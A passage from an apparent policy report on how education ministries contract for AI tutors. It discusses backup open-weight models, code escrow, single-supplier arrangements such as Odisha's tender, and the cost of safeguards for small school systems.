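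A ministry can get much of the benefit of running an open-weight model without owning the hardware. Several cloud companies may offer the same model, so a supplier can move between them and keep the same version. The contract can name such a model as the emergency replacement and require it to pass a simpler test than the main model. Pupils might then get plainer explanations for a month, which is better than having no tutor.

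In case the supplier itself fails, the ministry can use escrow, an arrangement in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the product's code and releases it if the supplier collapses. For an AI tutor, the deposit should also contain the standing instructions, the checked solutions, the filter settings and a record of which model versions they work with. The supplier has to renew the deposit after every important change, or the ministry will receive an outdated version of the product.

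Escrow fees are usually modest compared with the price of a national contract. Proving that the deposit works costs more, because an independent engineer has to build the tutor from it and run a lesson. A bankruptcy court may delay release of the code. A ministry with no programmers would also need a university or rival firm ready to take it over, so escrow makes most sense for a tutor built specially for one country. For an ordinary product with several competitors, good data exports and a second supplier would get pupils back to work sooner.

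### When one supplier is the better choice

A small ministry has a strong case for hiring one firm to do everything. Odisha's tender called for 51 field coordinators, one for about every 15 schools, and a five-person central helpdesk. A head teacher whose tablet won't load a lesson can call one number, and the supplier can't blame another contractor for the tablet. Odisha also holds back 30 per cent of the payment for tablets until the whole system is running, including trained teachers and a working dashboard. This gives the prime contractor a reason to make sure people can use the tablets, although a tablet seller called the rule unfair because teacher training has nothing to do with delivering tablets.

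Most of the remedies also have fixed costs. Testing a second base model takes about as many hours for 5,000 pupils as for 500,000. If the extra tests, the escrow check and one more contract manager cost $60,000 a year, they add $12 per pupil in the small system and 12 cents in the large one. In the small system, these safeguards would cost far more than the tutor licence in the earlier example.

A small ministry should start with protections that need few staff. It can hire one supplier and still insist on monthly copies of its records, control of the tablets' administrator password, notice of model changes and a fixed price for renewal. It can pay quarterly rather than a year ahead, so that it loses at most three months' fees if the supplier goes bankrupt. Neighbouring countries with the same language or curriculum could share more expensive work, such as testing a replacement model. They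 would first have to agree on the tests, which may take longer than writing them.
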